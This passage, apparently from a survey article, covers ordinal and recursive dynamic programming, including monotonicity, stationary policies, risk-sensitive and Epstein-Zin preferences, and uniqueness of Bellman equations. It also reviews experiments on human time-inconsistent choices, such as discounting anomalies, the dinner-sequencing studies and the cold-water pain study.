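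Some published methods based on Mitten's approach violated monotonicity. In *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* (1981), Sniedovich examined a procedure for dividing tasks among assembly line stations when task times are uncertain. The procedure did not satisfy monotonicity in general, so its solutions were not guaranteed to be optimal. It did give optimal solutions for one class of problems, but an ordinary dynamic programme could solve those too. In *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem*, he found a similar flaw in Edward Kao's method for planning a round trip with random travel times, though he thought the method was still useful as a heuristic. *Generalized Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization* (1989) presented a method that guarantees an optimal answer without monotonicity, and tested it on a version of Kao's problem.

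These cases suggest that having a ranking does not remove the need for the mathematics. A decision maker can answer every question in Mitten's dialogue sincerely and still get a bad plan, because no one can tell from a single answer whether monotonicity holds.

### Plans without an end

If a problem never ends, there is no last stage to start from. Sobel (1975), in *Ordinal Dynamic Programming*, extended Mitten's approach to infinite horizons, with and without chance. He proved that an optimal policy exists if and only if some stationary policy is optimal. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every date, so the agent's action depends only on its state. (Stationarity of preferences is a different property.)

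One direction is immediate, because an optimal stationary policy is an optimal policy. The converse can be reconstructed from three conditions. Here "at least as good" means at least as good from every state.

- The ranking is the same at every date, so we can compare a policy with its own continuation as if both started now.
- Monotonicity holds: if one policy is at least as good as another, this remains true when the same first rule comes before both.
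- A limit condition holds. Suppose we put a rule f in front of a policy again and again, and each policy in the resulting sequence is at least as good as the one before. Then using f for ever is at least as good as every policy in the sequence.

The proof repeats the first step of an optimal policy:

1. Let π be an optimal policy. Call its first rule f and the rest of it ρ, so that π is "f, then ρ".
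2. Since π is optimal, it is at least as good as ρ. By monotonicity, "f, then π" is at least as good as "f, then ρ", which is π itself.
3. Put f in front of both sides again. "f, f, then π" is at least as good as "f, then π", and so on for any number of repetitions.
4. By the limit condition, using f for ever is at least as good as π. It is therefore optimal, and it is stationary.

Without the limit condition, the result can fail. Suppose a guard can check one of two doors each night, and all that matters is that both doors are checked infinitely often. Adding a night at the start does not affect this, so monotonicity holds. Alternating between the doors is optimal. But if the guard's state is the same every night, a fixed rule without coin tosses makes the guard always check the same door, which is as bad as any plan. The proof fails at step 4, because checking the front door for any finite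 number of nights and then alternating is optimal, but checking only the front door is not.

Sobel's theorem does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, gives an example with undiscounted rewards, in which the agent can choose between two endless streams:

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ... and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...

The running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, ... and 1, 3, 3, 5, ..., so the stream with the higher total changes at every step. If a stream counts as at least as good only when its total eventually stays at least as high, neither stream is at least as good as the other, and there is no optimal policy. Jonsson uses an explicit limit axiom, under which one stream is at least as good as another if, for every n from some point on, it is better when both are cut off after n steps. That axiom does not rank these two streams either.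 Comparing the long-run averages of their running totals makes them equally good. Jonsson proves that under the limit axiom, Koopmans's stationarity and three other conditions, any policy that is optimal among stationary policies is also optimal among them by the averaging criterion.

### Improving a policy by comparisons

Sobel also showed that policy improvement works with rankings. This method starts with any stationary policy and looks for a change that makes it better. He proved this for two versions, one named after Howard and Blackwell and the other after Eaton and Zadeh.

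The argument again relies on repetition. Let F be the policy of using rule f for ever, and suppose the decision maker finds a rule g such that "g once, then F" is at least as good as F from every state and better from at least one. By monotonicity, "g twice, then F" is at least as good as "g once, then F", and so on. By the limit condition, using g for ever is at least as good as "g once, then F", so it is better than F from at least one state and worse from none. To find this improvement, the decision maker only has to compare policies that differ in their first step.

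A policy may be far from optimal even if no single change improves it. Suppose the worker who judges a career by its worst year can earn 20 or 50 each year, and her current policy is to always earn 20. Earning 50 for one year and then returning to 20 leaves her worst year at 20, so the procedure finds no improvement and stops, although earning 50 every year is better. Beals and Koopmans's planner, who saves everything for ever, has the same problem.

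To conclude that the final policy is optimal, we also need a limit condition in the other direction. If replacing more and more of a policy's opening steps never makes it better, then replacing all of them must not make it better either. The worst-year ranking violates this condition. Discounted sums of bounded rewards satisfy it because steps far enough in the future have almost no weight.

Blair (1981) presented *Axioms and examples related to ordinal dynamic programming* as a continuation of Sobel's work, not a correction. The version published in 1984 generalises several of Sobel's 1975 results and gives examples that distinguish his 1975 treatment from the one in his 1980 paper on ordinal sequential games.

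### When only the rewards are ranked

Mitten and Sobel assume a ranking of whole plans. A designer may know much less, for example only that one zone is more dangerous for a robot than another. Weng (2011) studies what can be done with a ranking of individual rewards in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a decision problem with chance, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

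The order of the rewards alone does not determine the best policy. In Weng's example, the agent starts in state 1 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Action a brings a small reward and keeps the agent in state 1. Action b brings a big reward, but half the time it leads to state 2, where the agent gets nothing for one step before returning to state 1.

| Big, small and no reward | Value of always choosing a | Value of always choosing b |
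|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | **3.2** |
| 10, 9, 0 | **18** | 16 |

Both sets of numbers preserve the order, and each gives a ranking of plans that satisfies monotonicity. They differ in how much of one reward makes up for the loss of another. In Mitten's dialogue, the decision maker supplies this trade-off by comparing whole continuations.

Weng then describes each trajectory by how often each reward level occurs in it, giving later occurrences less weight, and puts three axioms on the ranking of these counts. The ranking must be complete and transitive. Adding one more occurrence of the same level to two trajectories must not change their order. Any advantage, repeated often enough, must outweigh any disadvantage. Together these axioms imply that each level has a numerical reward and that trajectories are ranked by the sum of their rewards. A lexicographic ranking satisfies the first two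 axioms but violates the third, because one occurrence of the top level outweighs any number of occurrences of the next.

To choose the numbers, Weng suggests a reference point, such as a path through the danger zones that the designer finds acceptable. The agent then maximises how often its rewards beat those on the reference path. It might seem simpler to do without a reference point and compare policies directly, preferring the one whose rewards beat the other's more often. But this can produce a cycle, as in an example with five reward levels:

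| Policy | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 49% | 0% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

When we draw one reward at random from each of two policies, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time, and C beats A about 74% of the time. If these three policies are the possible continuations from some state, none is best, so working backwards cannot continue from that state to earlier ones.

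In a later paper, *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Weng ranks policies by their median reward instead, which requires only an order on rewards and never produces a cycle. But medians violate monotonicity. Suppose that in state s, policy A gives 48% low and 52% high rewards, while policy B gives 38% low and 62% middling ones. A's median is high and B's is middling, so A ranks higher. Suppose also that from an earlier state, the agent reaches s half the time and otherwise reaches a state where 60% of rewards are low and 40% are middling. From the earlier state, A gives 54% low rewards, so its median is low. B gives 49% low and 51% middling rewards, so its median is middling and B ranks higher.

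Weng proves that for any starting state some stationary policy has the best median, but the best policy may differ from one starting state to another. This difference comes from what might have happened instead of reaching a particular state, not from the agent's past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom rules out this kind of influence.

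## Adding risk: which attitudes to chance allow recursion, 1978–2026

An agent receives 0 or 1 on the flip of a fair coin. It sees the result and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. It ranks plans by the mean of the total minus three times the variance (the average squared distance from the mean).

| Plan | Total if the coin pays 0 | Total if the coin pays 1 | Mean | Variance | Score |
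|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Take the opposite of the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Always take 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Copy the coin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The best plan is to take the opposite of what the coin paid. But once the coin has paid 1, no uncertainty is left. Taking 1 brings the total to 2 and taking 0 leaves it at 1, so the agent takes 1. It also takes 1 if the coin has paid 0, so it follows a plan that scores 0.75. Working backwards gives the same result because it starts from those final choices. Bowling and colleagues describe the example in general form. With these payoffs, the reversal occurs whenever the penalty is more than twice the variance.

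The recursion breaks because the score violates independence. It ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1, but mixing each half and half with another certain 1 reverses the order, because the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. In the example, the coin flip creates these mixtures. The score is also strange because it ranks one plan below another even though the first never yields less and yields more half the time. This defect does not explain the failure, since Weng's median lacks it and fails too.

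### Hammond's theorem and Machina's reply

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this link between independence and consistent planning into a theorem. He considers decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events that end in consequences, and a rule that names the acceptable options at each choice. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the three main conditions:

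- The rule covers every possible finite tree.
- If we cut off everything before a choice and treat the rest as a new tree, the rule still recommends the same options there.
- If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever their shape. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

Behaviour that meets all three conditions maximises a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. If the ranking is also continuous, it can be represented by expected utility. Without continuity, the conditions also allow lexicographic rankings, such as one that orders lotteries by the probability of the best outcome and, if those are equal, by the probability of the second best.

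Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, set out the core of the argument with two trees. In the first, the agent chooses between lotteries p and q. In the second, it reaches the same choice with probability α and otherwise gets r. An agent that takes p in the first tree must also take p in the second, because once it reaches the choice, the rest of the second tree is identical to the first. Its plan for the second tree therefore favours "p with probability α, otherwise r" over "q with probability α, otherwise r". By the third condition, it would also prefer the first mixture if offered the two directly, so its preferences satisfy independence.

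Grilo (2026), in a summary with the same title as Hammond's paper, acknowledges that the completeness of the ranking is easy to obtain. Hammond's rule must always name some acceptable option, so an agent that cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily looks just like an agent that finds them equally good.

Hammond considers the second condition almost a tautology, since an agent who reaches a choice faces only the rest of the tree. The third is more open to dispute. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that it already contains the separability that critics of independence reject. He describes a risk that an agent ran but that did not materialise as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant (quoted in Gul and Lantto).

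After the coin toss yields 1, an agent of Machina's kind still evaluates the whole gamble, including the half that did not happen, so it takes 0 as planned. Had it received a certain 1 instead, it would have taken another 1, because it prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. The running total is the same in both cases but the choices differ, so adding that total to the state is not enough to make the agent's preferences memoryless. The agent must also remember the gamble and what it would have done had the coin fallen the other way.

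Hammond answers by counting anything that matters, such as regret, as part of the consequence. He accepts that consequentialism then has little content until someone specifies what counts as a consequence. Anyone who builds an agent makes the same decision when choosing what to include in the state, and storing everything that might have happened takes a lot of memory.

To work backwards, an agent must be able to settle each final choice without knowing its plans for the others. Gul and Lantto give the example of a commuter with two best plans: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Under this requirement, driving in the rain and walking in the sun must also be a best plan. For agents that plan consistently and whose ranking of lotteries is continuous and respects dominance, they prove that the requirement is equivalent to betweenness,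 meaning that if two lotteries are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good.

Under betweenness, which is weaker than independence, the agent can act as an expected-utility maximiser within any one tree, but its utility function may change from tree to tree. Values it has worked out in one problem may therefore not hold in another, even when the two problems share the same final part. A value function that the agent can reuse wherever a state occurs requires independence.

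### When the news arrives

In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus kept the independence axiom but applied it separately at each date. In their model, an agent ranks lotteries that specify both what may happen and when each uncertainty resolves. A coin tossed today for a prize next year and one tossed next year for the same prize give the same probability distribution over trajectories, but the agent may prefer one to the other.

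Their preferences lead to a Bellman equation that we can write as

V(s) = max over a of W( r(s, a), M[V(s′)] )

where W is Koopmans's aggregator and M is a certainty equivalent, the sure value that the agent ranks equal to the gamble over V(s′). The replacement argument behind Bellman's principle still works as long as M and W rise when the continuation improves. Stachurski and Zhang (2026), in *Isomorphic Dynamic Programs*, give one version, which they note is hard to analyse directly:

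V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β (E V(s′)^ρ)^(1/ρ) ].

Let ρ = ½ and β = 0.9. A woman will receive 9 next year for certain, and either 0 or 80 the year after, depending on a coin toss. She has no decisions to make.

- If the coin lands in the second year, the gamble is worth (½√0 + ½√80)² = 20 to her at that point. Next year's value is then 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27.
- If the coin lands next year, next year's value is either 9 or 9 + 0.9 × 80 = 81. Seen from today, that gamble is worth (½√9 + ½√81)² = 36.

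She prefers the early toss, even though she cannot act on the news. The square-root rule lowers the value of a gamble less when a sure amount comes with it, and early news combines the gamble with the 9. With plain averages instead of square roots, both cases would be worth 45. An agent that satisfies independence over whole trajectories is indifferent to the timing of news. If it is also memoryless, its W is linear in the continuation, which is the form that the theorems of 2019–2023 give for learning agents.

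Her preferences are recursive and time consistent, but they violate Hammond's third condition, because she ranks the two trees differently even though they offer the same lotteries over payments. Hammond could reply that the date on which she gets the news is also a consequence.

### Separating risk from time

In the standard discounted model with a power function for utility, one parameter does two jobs. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, point out that a person's readiness to move consumption between dates is then the reciprocal of their relative risk aversion. Nobody has shown that people who dislike gambles must also dislike uneven incomes to the same degree. In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a form, building on Kreps and Porteus, that gives each attitude its own parameter:

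V(s) = max over a of { (1 − β) r(s, a)^α + β (E V(s′)^ρ)^(α/ρ) }^(1/α)

A lower α means a stronger preference for an even path over time, and a lower ρ means a stronger aversion to risk. When α = ρ, raising both sides to the power α turns the equation back into an ordinary discounted sum.

An agent with β = ½ chooses between two options over two periods. The first gives 1 now and 9 later for certain. The second depends on a coin tossed at the start, and gives either 1 in both periods or 9 in both.

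| | α = ½, ρ = ½ | α = ½, ρ = 1 | α = 1, ρ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now, 9 later, for certain | 4 | 4 | **5** |
| Coin: 1 in both periods or 9 in both | 4 | **5** | 4 |

The standard model, in the first column, assigns the two prospects the same value. The agent in the second column dislikes unevenness but not risk, so it chooses the coin. The agent in the third column chooses the other prospect.

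This separation makes the agent care when risk resolves. It prefers early news if ρ is less than α, and late news if ρ is greater. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) study a consumer who decides how much to save and how to invest the savings. They derive the exact conditions under which the consumer can be time consistent, keep separate attitudes to time and risk, and be indifferent to when risk resolves, all at once. They also find that realistic departures from their sufficient conditions can cause surprisingly small departures from time consistency.

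### Better whatever happens

Epstein–Zin preferences satisfy the monotonicity that Mitten required, since a better continuation never makes the whole worse. They can still violate another condition, also called monotonicity, which requires one option to rank above another if it gives a better stream whatever the random outcome. For example, the agent with α = 1 and ρ = ½ from the last column of the table can choose between two plans, with a coin landing after the first period.

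| | Today | Later, heads | Later, tails | Value if heads were certain | Value if tails were certain | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 9 | 81 | 4.5 | 40.5 | **18** |
| Plan B | 10 | 0 | 72 | **5** | **41** | 14 |

The agent chooses plan A, although plan B is better whether the coin shows heads or tails. By its own standards, it is certain to regret this choice. The Bellman equation correctly finds the plan that the preferences rank highest, so the problem is not in the equation.

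Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, worked out the form of every ranking that is both recursive and monotone in this second sense, for lotteries over infinite horizons that resolve over time. The class includes Uzawa–Epstein preferences, whose discount factor varies with consumption as in the food example. It also includes risk-sensitive preferences, which use an exponential certainty equivalent:

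V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + (β/λ) ln E exp(λV(s′)) ]

with λ negative for an agent that dislikes risk. The class leaves out several of the models that Epstein and Zin, and independently Philippe Weil, had proposed. With the exponential rule, adding 9 to every outcome of a gamble adds exactly 9 to its certainty equivalent, so moving a sure amount from one date to another can't produce the reversal between A and B.

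Much the same restriction appears when the agent doesn't know the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that recursivity, together with the usual dynamic version of monotonicity, forces constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This excludes an agent that becomes more willing to accept unknown odds as it gets richer. Stepwise optimisation can proceed with or without the monotonicity condition, so whether to give up that condition or such an agent is a question about preferences.

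### What an agent can optimise about its total reward

A designer may care about a single feature of the return (the total reward), such as its average, its median or its average in the worst 10% of cases. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) asked which of these features stepwise optimisation can maximise exactly in every problem with finitely many steps and no discounting. They let the agent carry the whole probability distribution of future reward from step to step, so lost information could not explain any failure.

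Apart from relabellings that keep the same order, the only continuous objectives that allow recursion are the mean and the exponential utility (1/λ) ln E exp(λR), where R is the return. The proof starts from two properties that any such objective must have. First, it must satisfy independence, because the agent settles its choice in each possible next state separately. Second, adding the same amount to every outcome of two gambles must not reverse their order, because the agent's choice cannot depend on what it has already collected. The variance score violates only independence, while the traveller's goal of maximising the chance of arriving within ten hours violates only the second property.

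The rest of the argument is short:

1. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous objective that satisfies independence ranks gambles by the expected value of some function f of the return.
2. Adding c to every outcome replaces f(x) with f(x + c), and the ranking must stay the same.
3. Utilities are unique apart from zero and unit, so f(x + c) = A(c)f(x) + B(c) for some numbers A(c) and B(c).
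4. The only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this for every c are straight lines, which give the mean, and exponentials.

With λ = −1, an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth about 0.57, and an even chance of 10 or 12 is worth about 10.57. The agent gives up the same 0.43 of expected value for certainty, however much it already has.

An agent can evaluate a fixed policy by more criteria than it can optimise. Marthe and colleagues note that dynamic programming computes the variance and every other moment of a fixed policy exactly. For features such as the average of the worst cases, it can carry an approximate distribution forward, and they prove that the error grows at most with the square of the number of steps. In a test with 70 steps and a coin toss at each, the growth matched that bound. The coin example shows that this does not extend to choosing the policy with the best variance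 score, and a better approximation would not help.

State augmentation can help with the variance score if the designer also fixes a target m for the return R. The variance is the smallest average squared distance from any target, so the mean minus three times the variance equals the largest value, over all m, of E[R − 3(R − m)²]. For a fixed m, this is an ordinary expected utility of the return. With m = 1, totals of 0, 1 and 2 are worth −3, 1 and −1. An agent whose state includes the running total now works backwards correctly. It takes 0 after the coin has paid 1 and takes 1 after the coin has paid 0, which gives the best score of 1. The designer must search over m and hold the agent to the best one. The target serves the same purpose as the memory that Machina's agent needs. Marthe and colleagues mention similar methods for the average of the worst cases, and warn that the extra continuous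 dimension means they need much more computation in practice.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Both Bommier and colleagues and Marthe and colleagues allow exponential attitudes to risk, for similar reasons. A sure amount, whether consumed today or already collected, must not change how the agent ranks the remaining gambles. With a discount factor below 1, however, the results seem to conflict. Risk-sensitive preferences remain in the class Bommier and colleagues describe, but Marthe and colleagues report that stepwise optimisation of an exponential utility of the return no longer works in its simple form.

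The theorems differ in what they rank. If the return is r + βG, where G is the return from the next step onward, its exponential utility is exp(λr) × exp(λβG). The agent should therefore use the risk parameter λβ for G, λβ² a step later, and so on. A method from 1987 does this and finds the best policy, but that policy depends on the date. The recursive version keeps the same λ at every date, so the agent can follow one rule forever. However, this version is not a function of the return's distribution alone, because an agent that uses it prefers to learn about its return earlier.

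A designer who wants both discounting and exponential risk aversion must therefore accept either a policy that depends on the date or an agent that will give up reward for information it cannot use. Only maximising the mean return avoids both problems. This is a practical argument for building risk-neutral agents with carefully chosen rewards, but it is not evidence that the people whose goals they serve are risk-neutral.

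### Does the equation have one solution?

A Bellman equation is useful only if it identifies the right value. For discounted sums of bounded rewards, the usual proof that it does relies on contraction. When any two guesses for V are substituted into the right-hand side, the largest gap between the results is at most β < 1 times the largest gap between the guesses. Two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, which contradicts this bound, so the equation has only one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess.

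In the job seeker's problem without retirement, the unknown is the value of refusing an offer. Guesses of 0 and 500 both approach the true value, about 445. They become 380 and 470 after one round, 416 and 456.5 after two, and about 432 and 450 after three.

Many recursive preferences lack the contraction property. If the Epstein–Zin agent with α = ½ and β = ½ receives 1 in every period without risk, its value satisfies V = (½ + ½√V)². Putting guesses of 0 and 0.01 into the right-hand side gives 0.25 and 0.3025, so the gap between them grows more than fivefold. The equation still has only one solution, V = 1, so contraction is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness.

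Other equations really do have several solutions. In an example from Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *Do Not Blame Bellman*, an agent with a stock x of some good consumes z and keeps the rest, and its Bellman equation is

V(x) = max over z of min{ x, δz + V(x − z) }, with δ between 0 and 1.

If δ = 0.9, then V(x) = 0.9x is a solution, and any amount of consumption is optimal. But V(x) = x is also a solution, and under it zero consumption is optimal. Repeated substitution gives the first solution if it starts from V(x) = 0 and the second if it starts from V(x) = x.

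The ambiguity arises before the agent optimises anything. If the agent never consumes, the value U of that policy must satisfy U(x) = min{x, U(x)}, and every number from 0 to x does. Bloise and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution if the aggregator gives every policy exactly one value.

When the equation has several solutions, they recommend the greatest, because some policy with the same rule at every date achieves it, while other solutions may require rules that change over time. This recommendation is for cases where every utility that fits the aggregator is a legitimate goal. In the example, an agent following the greatest solution saves everything for ever, and someone who thinks a good has no value until somebody consumes it would reject the corresponding utility. The axioms have to specify which utility is meant, because the equation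 can have several solutions.

### Conditions from 2017 to 2026

Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, gave exact conditions for one class of recursive utilities but did not cover the choice of a best policy. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak include that choice, combining the Epstein–Zin (constant-elasticity) aggregator over time with the exponential certainty equivalent. If each period's utility lies between two positive bounds and mild continuity conditions hold, every policy that uses the same rule at each date has exactly one value, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and the rule that solves it is optimal.

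Their uniqueness proof uses proportions instead of distances. If we cut a guess by 10%, the right-hand side falls by less than 10%, because today's reward does not shrink. Now suppose that U and V are two solutions and that V is below U somewhere. Let t be the largest fraction for which V is at least tU everywhere. Substituting V and tU into the right-hand side leaves V unchanged but turns tU into something larger by a definite margin. V must therefore be at least some larger fraction of U everywhere, which contradicts the choice of t.

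Stachurski and Zhang instead change the scale on which values are measured. They call two dynamic programmes isomorphic if a reversible, order-preserving transformation of the values turns each policy's equation in one programme into that policy's equation in the other. Isomorphic programmes have the same optimal policies, and if one has a unique solution, so does the other. For example, substituting w = √V into V = (½ + ½√V)² gives w = ½ + ½w, and each iteration of this equation halves the distance between any two values of w.

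The choice of scale also affects accuracy when a computer can store only an approximate value function. Stachurski and Zhang tested this on a two-sector economic model whose exact solution is known. They chose a scale on which the value function is less curved and used the same grid and number of rounds as for the original problem. Across ten versions of the model, the error was 63 to 179 times smaller.

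They also settle when Epstein–Zin problems with finitely many states have a solution at all if the discount factor varies with outside circumstances. When the discount factors are independent from one period to the next, and under a further condition on how states follow one another, the requirement is

(E β^θ)^(1/θ) < 1, where θ = ρ/α.

If this condition fails, lifetime values and optimal policies are not well defined. A discount factor above 1 in some periods does not by itself violate the condition. Let β be 1.2 or 0.7 with equal probability. If α = ρ, then θ = 1 and the left-hand side is 0.95, so the problem has a solution. If α = −1 and ρ = −3, then θ = 3 and the left-hand side is about 1.01, so the problem has no solution. Whether an infinite-horizon problem has a solution can therefore depend on the agent's attitude to risk as well as its patience.

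## What experiments since 1981 found about human choices over time

Koopmans and his successors worked out what follows if preferences over time meet certain conditions, but Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already argued that most people's preferences do not meet them. He considered a consumer who weights each future date by how far away it is and can revise his plan at any time. Strotz proved that this consumer is sure to keep to his original plan only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with every unit of time, which economists call exponential discounting. The consumer then gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as he did in 1956, so he has no reason to change how he divides spending between them.

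Preferences can depend on calendar dates without becoming inconsistent over time. In Strotz's example, a man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. He would enjoy the same champagne less a week later, which violates stationarity. But 26 September is his birthday whenever he thinks about it, so he doesn't change his mind as the date approaches.

### A chore put off

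Suppose a student must do a chore on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and that the effort will be 6, 9 or 14 respectively. She counts today's effort in full and any later effort at half.

| | Do it on Monday | Do it on Tuesday | Do it on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost as she sees it on Monday | 6 | **4.5** | 7 |
| Cost as she sees it on Tuesday | – | 9 | **7** |

On Monday she thinks Tuesday is the best day, but on Tuesday she prefers Wednesday. She uses the same rule every day, so her preferences are time invariant, but they are neither stationary nor time consistent. With a constant daily discount factor γ, she would compare 9γ with 14γ² on Monday and 9 with 14γ on Tuesday, and she would rank the two days the same way both times.

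What she ends up doing depends on how she deals with the conflict:

- If she simply replans each day, she does the chore on Wednesday. Strotz calls people who behave like this spendthrifts.
- If she can commit herself on Monday, she does it on Tuesday. She would accept an extra cost of up to 1.5 on Monday to make the commitment stick, because her best alternative costs 6.
- If she can't commit but foresees her change of mind, she knows that putting the chore off until Tuesday really means Wednesday. She compares 6 with 7 and does it on Monday. Strotz calls this consistent planning.

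Consistent planning works backwards, as the job seeker did, and every step is correct. Yet it selects the Monday plan, even though on Monday she ranks the Tuesday plan highest, because her later choices will follow a different ranking.

Strotz had no experiments. He pointed to savings clubs that pay poor interest, and to his own decision to take his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments even though he lost interest by doing so. He thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were certain. Because their tastes and opportunities may change, people will give something up to keep their options open, so someone who turns down a commitment may still be time inconsistent.

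### Discount rates that fall with delay

In 1981 Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be worth the same to them as $15 now. The median answers, which Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) report in their review, were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Someone who wanted $20 after one month and discounted every later month at the same rate would want more than $470 after a year.

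Researchers usually interpret these experiments as showing that stationarity fails, because a month's delay matters more to people when it starts today than when it starts next year. Thaler illustrated this with someone who is indifferent between one apple today and two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2014), in *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions*, describe a rival explanation, due to Daniel Read. People may discount less over a long delay when they consider it in one go than when they split it into parts. Suppose that a month's wait always multiplies the value of money by 0.75, but that a two-month wait multiplies it by 0.7 and not by 0.75², which is 0.56. Then $15 now beats $19 in one month, $19 in one month beats $24 in two, and $24 in two months beats $15 now. That would be worse for stepwise optimisation than a failure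 of stationarity, since a cycle has no best option. Thaler's money questions can't distinguish the two explanations, because every delay in them starts today.

Comparisons across studies suggest that discounting differs for delays of a year or less. Frederick and colleagues found that published estimates of the annual discount factor were higher in studies with longer delays. But Collins notes in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that this relationship disappears when studies with delays of a year or less are left out.

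### Dinners and difficult aunts

Thaler asked about single payments, while Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked about several events in a row. Of 95 Harvard undergraduates, 86% preferred a fancy French dinner to a Greek one. Of those, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when they chose the order of both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second. No single set of weights on the two months can produce both of these last two majorities, because the 80% result requires more weight on month one and the 57% result requires more on month two.

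The pattern stayed the same when "dinner at home" replaced the Greek restaurant. Most people eat at home on most nights, so the two questions then describe nearly the same pair of options. This result is a problem for all the axioms, because each assumes that a person's ranking of options doesn't depend on how they are described.

How much people want things to improve over time also depends on how far apart the events are. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the choice was between this weekend and the next, 90% put the aunt first. When it was between this weekend and one 26 weeks later, only 52% did. When it was between two consecutive weekends half a year away, 83% did. At least ten visitors must therefore have put the aunt first for both pairs of consecutive weekends but the friends first when the weekends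 were 26 weeks apart.

Another question tested independence between periods directly. In it, 51 visitors to the same museum chose between plans for five Saturday nights. Every plan included eating at home on the second and fourth nights.

| First Saturday | Third Saturday | Fifth Saturday | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | home | home | 12% |
| home | French | home | **88%** |
| French | home | lobster | **51%** |
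| home | French | lobster | 49% |

The two pairs differ only in the last dinner, which is the same for both options in each pair. At least 20 of the 51 visitors changed their answer because of it. In an earlier version with three weekends and 37 Yale undergraduates, a majority also postponed the French dinner when no lobster followed, and 54% had it first when lobster followed. In that version, the choice concerns the first two weekends and only the third varies between pairs, which is the case that Koopmans's initial-tradeoff independence covers.

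Violating that condition rules out a discounted sum but not a recursive equation with a general aggregator. The 88% are a bigger problem. If people prefer French dinners for ever to eating at home for ever, and they eat at home on all the other nights, stationarity and continuity together imply that the French dinner should come first. The majority's preference for saving it therefore conflicts with the postulates behind the aggregator itself, at least if people assume they will keep eating at home after the fifth Saturday.

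Loewenstein and Prelec explain the answers by a wish for improvement combined with a wish to spread good things out. At the end of each period, their model compares the utility so far with what an even spread of the same total would have given by then. Let d be the shortfall, which is positive when the better part is still to come. The value of a sequence is then

total utility + a × (sum of the d's) + b × (sum of their absolute values).

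A positive a rewards improvement, and a negative b penalises uneven spreading. Suppose a = 0.2, b = −0.4, and home, French and lobster dinners have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Over three weekends without lobster, the sequence with French first is worth 0.4 and the one with French second is worth 0.73. With lobster at the end, the values are 2.8 and 2.6, so the preference reverses, as it did in the survey. In this model, nobody can give the French dinner a final score on the night itself, because how evenly the good meals are spread depends on meals still to come.

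The dinners were hypothetical, and a 51 to 49 split may mean that many people were indifferent. But the preference for improvement also appears with larger stakes. In a 1991 survey by George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, 83% preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Anyone who can save would do better with the falling salary, because it pays the same total sooner.

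### More pain, better memory

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. They then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. A repeat of the experiment omitted the continuous discomfort ratings used in the first, and 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial.

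The students seem to have judged each trial by its worst and final moments and largely ignored its length. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell clearly during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11, for whom the ending was hardly better, split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues cite similar results from colonoscopy patients. The procedure took between 4 and 69 minutes, and its length had no significant effect on how bad the patients later said it was.

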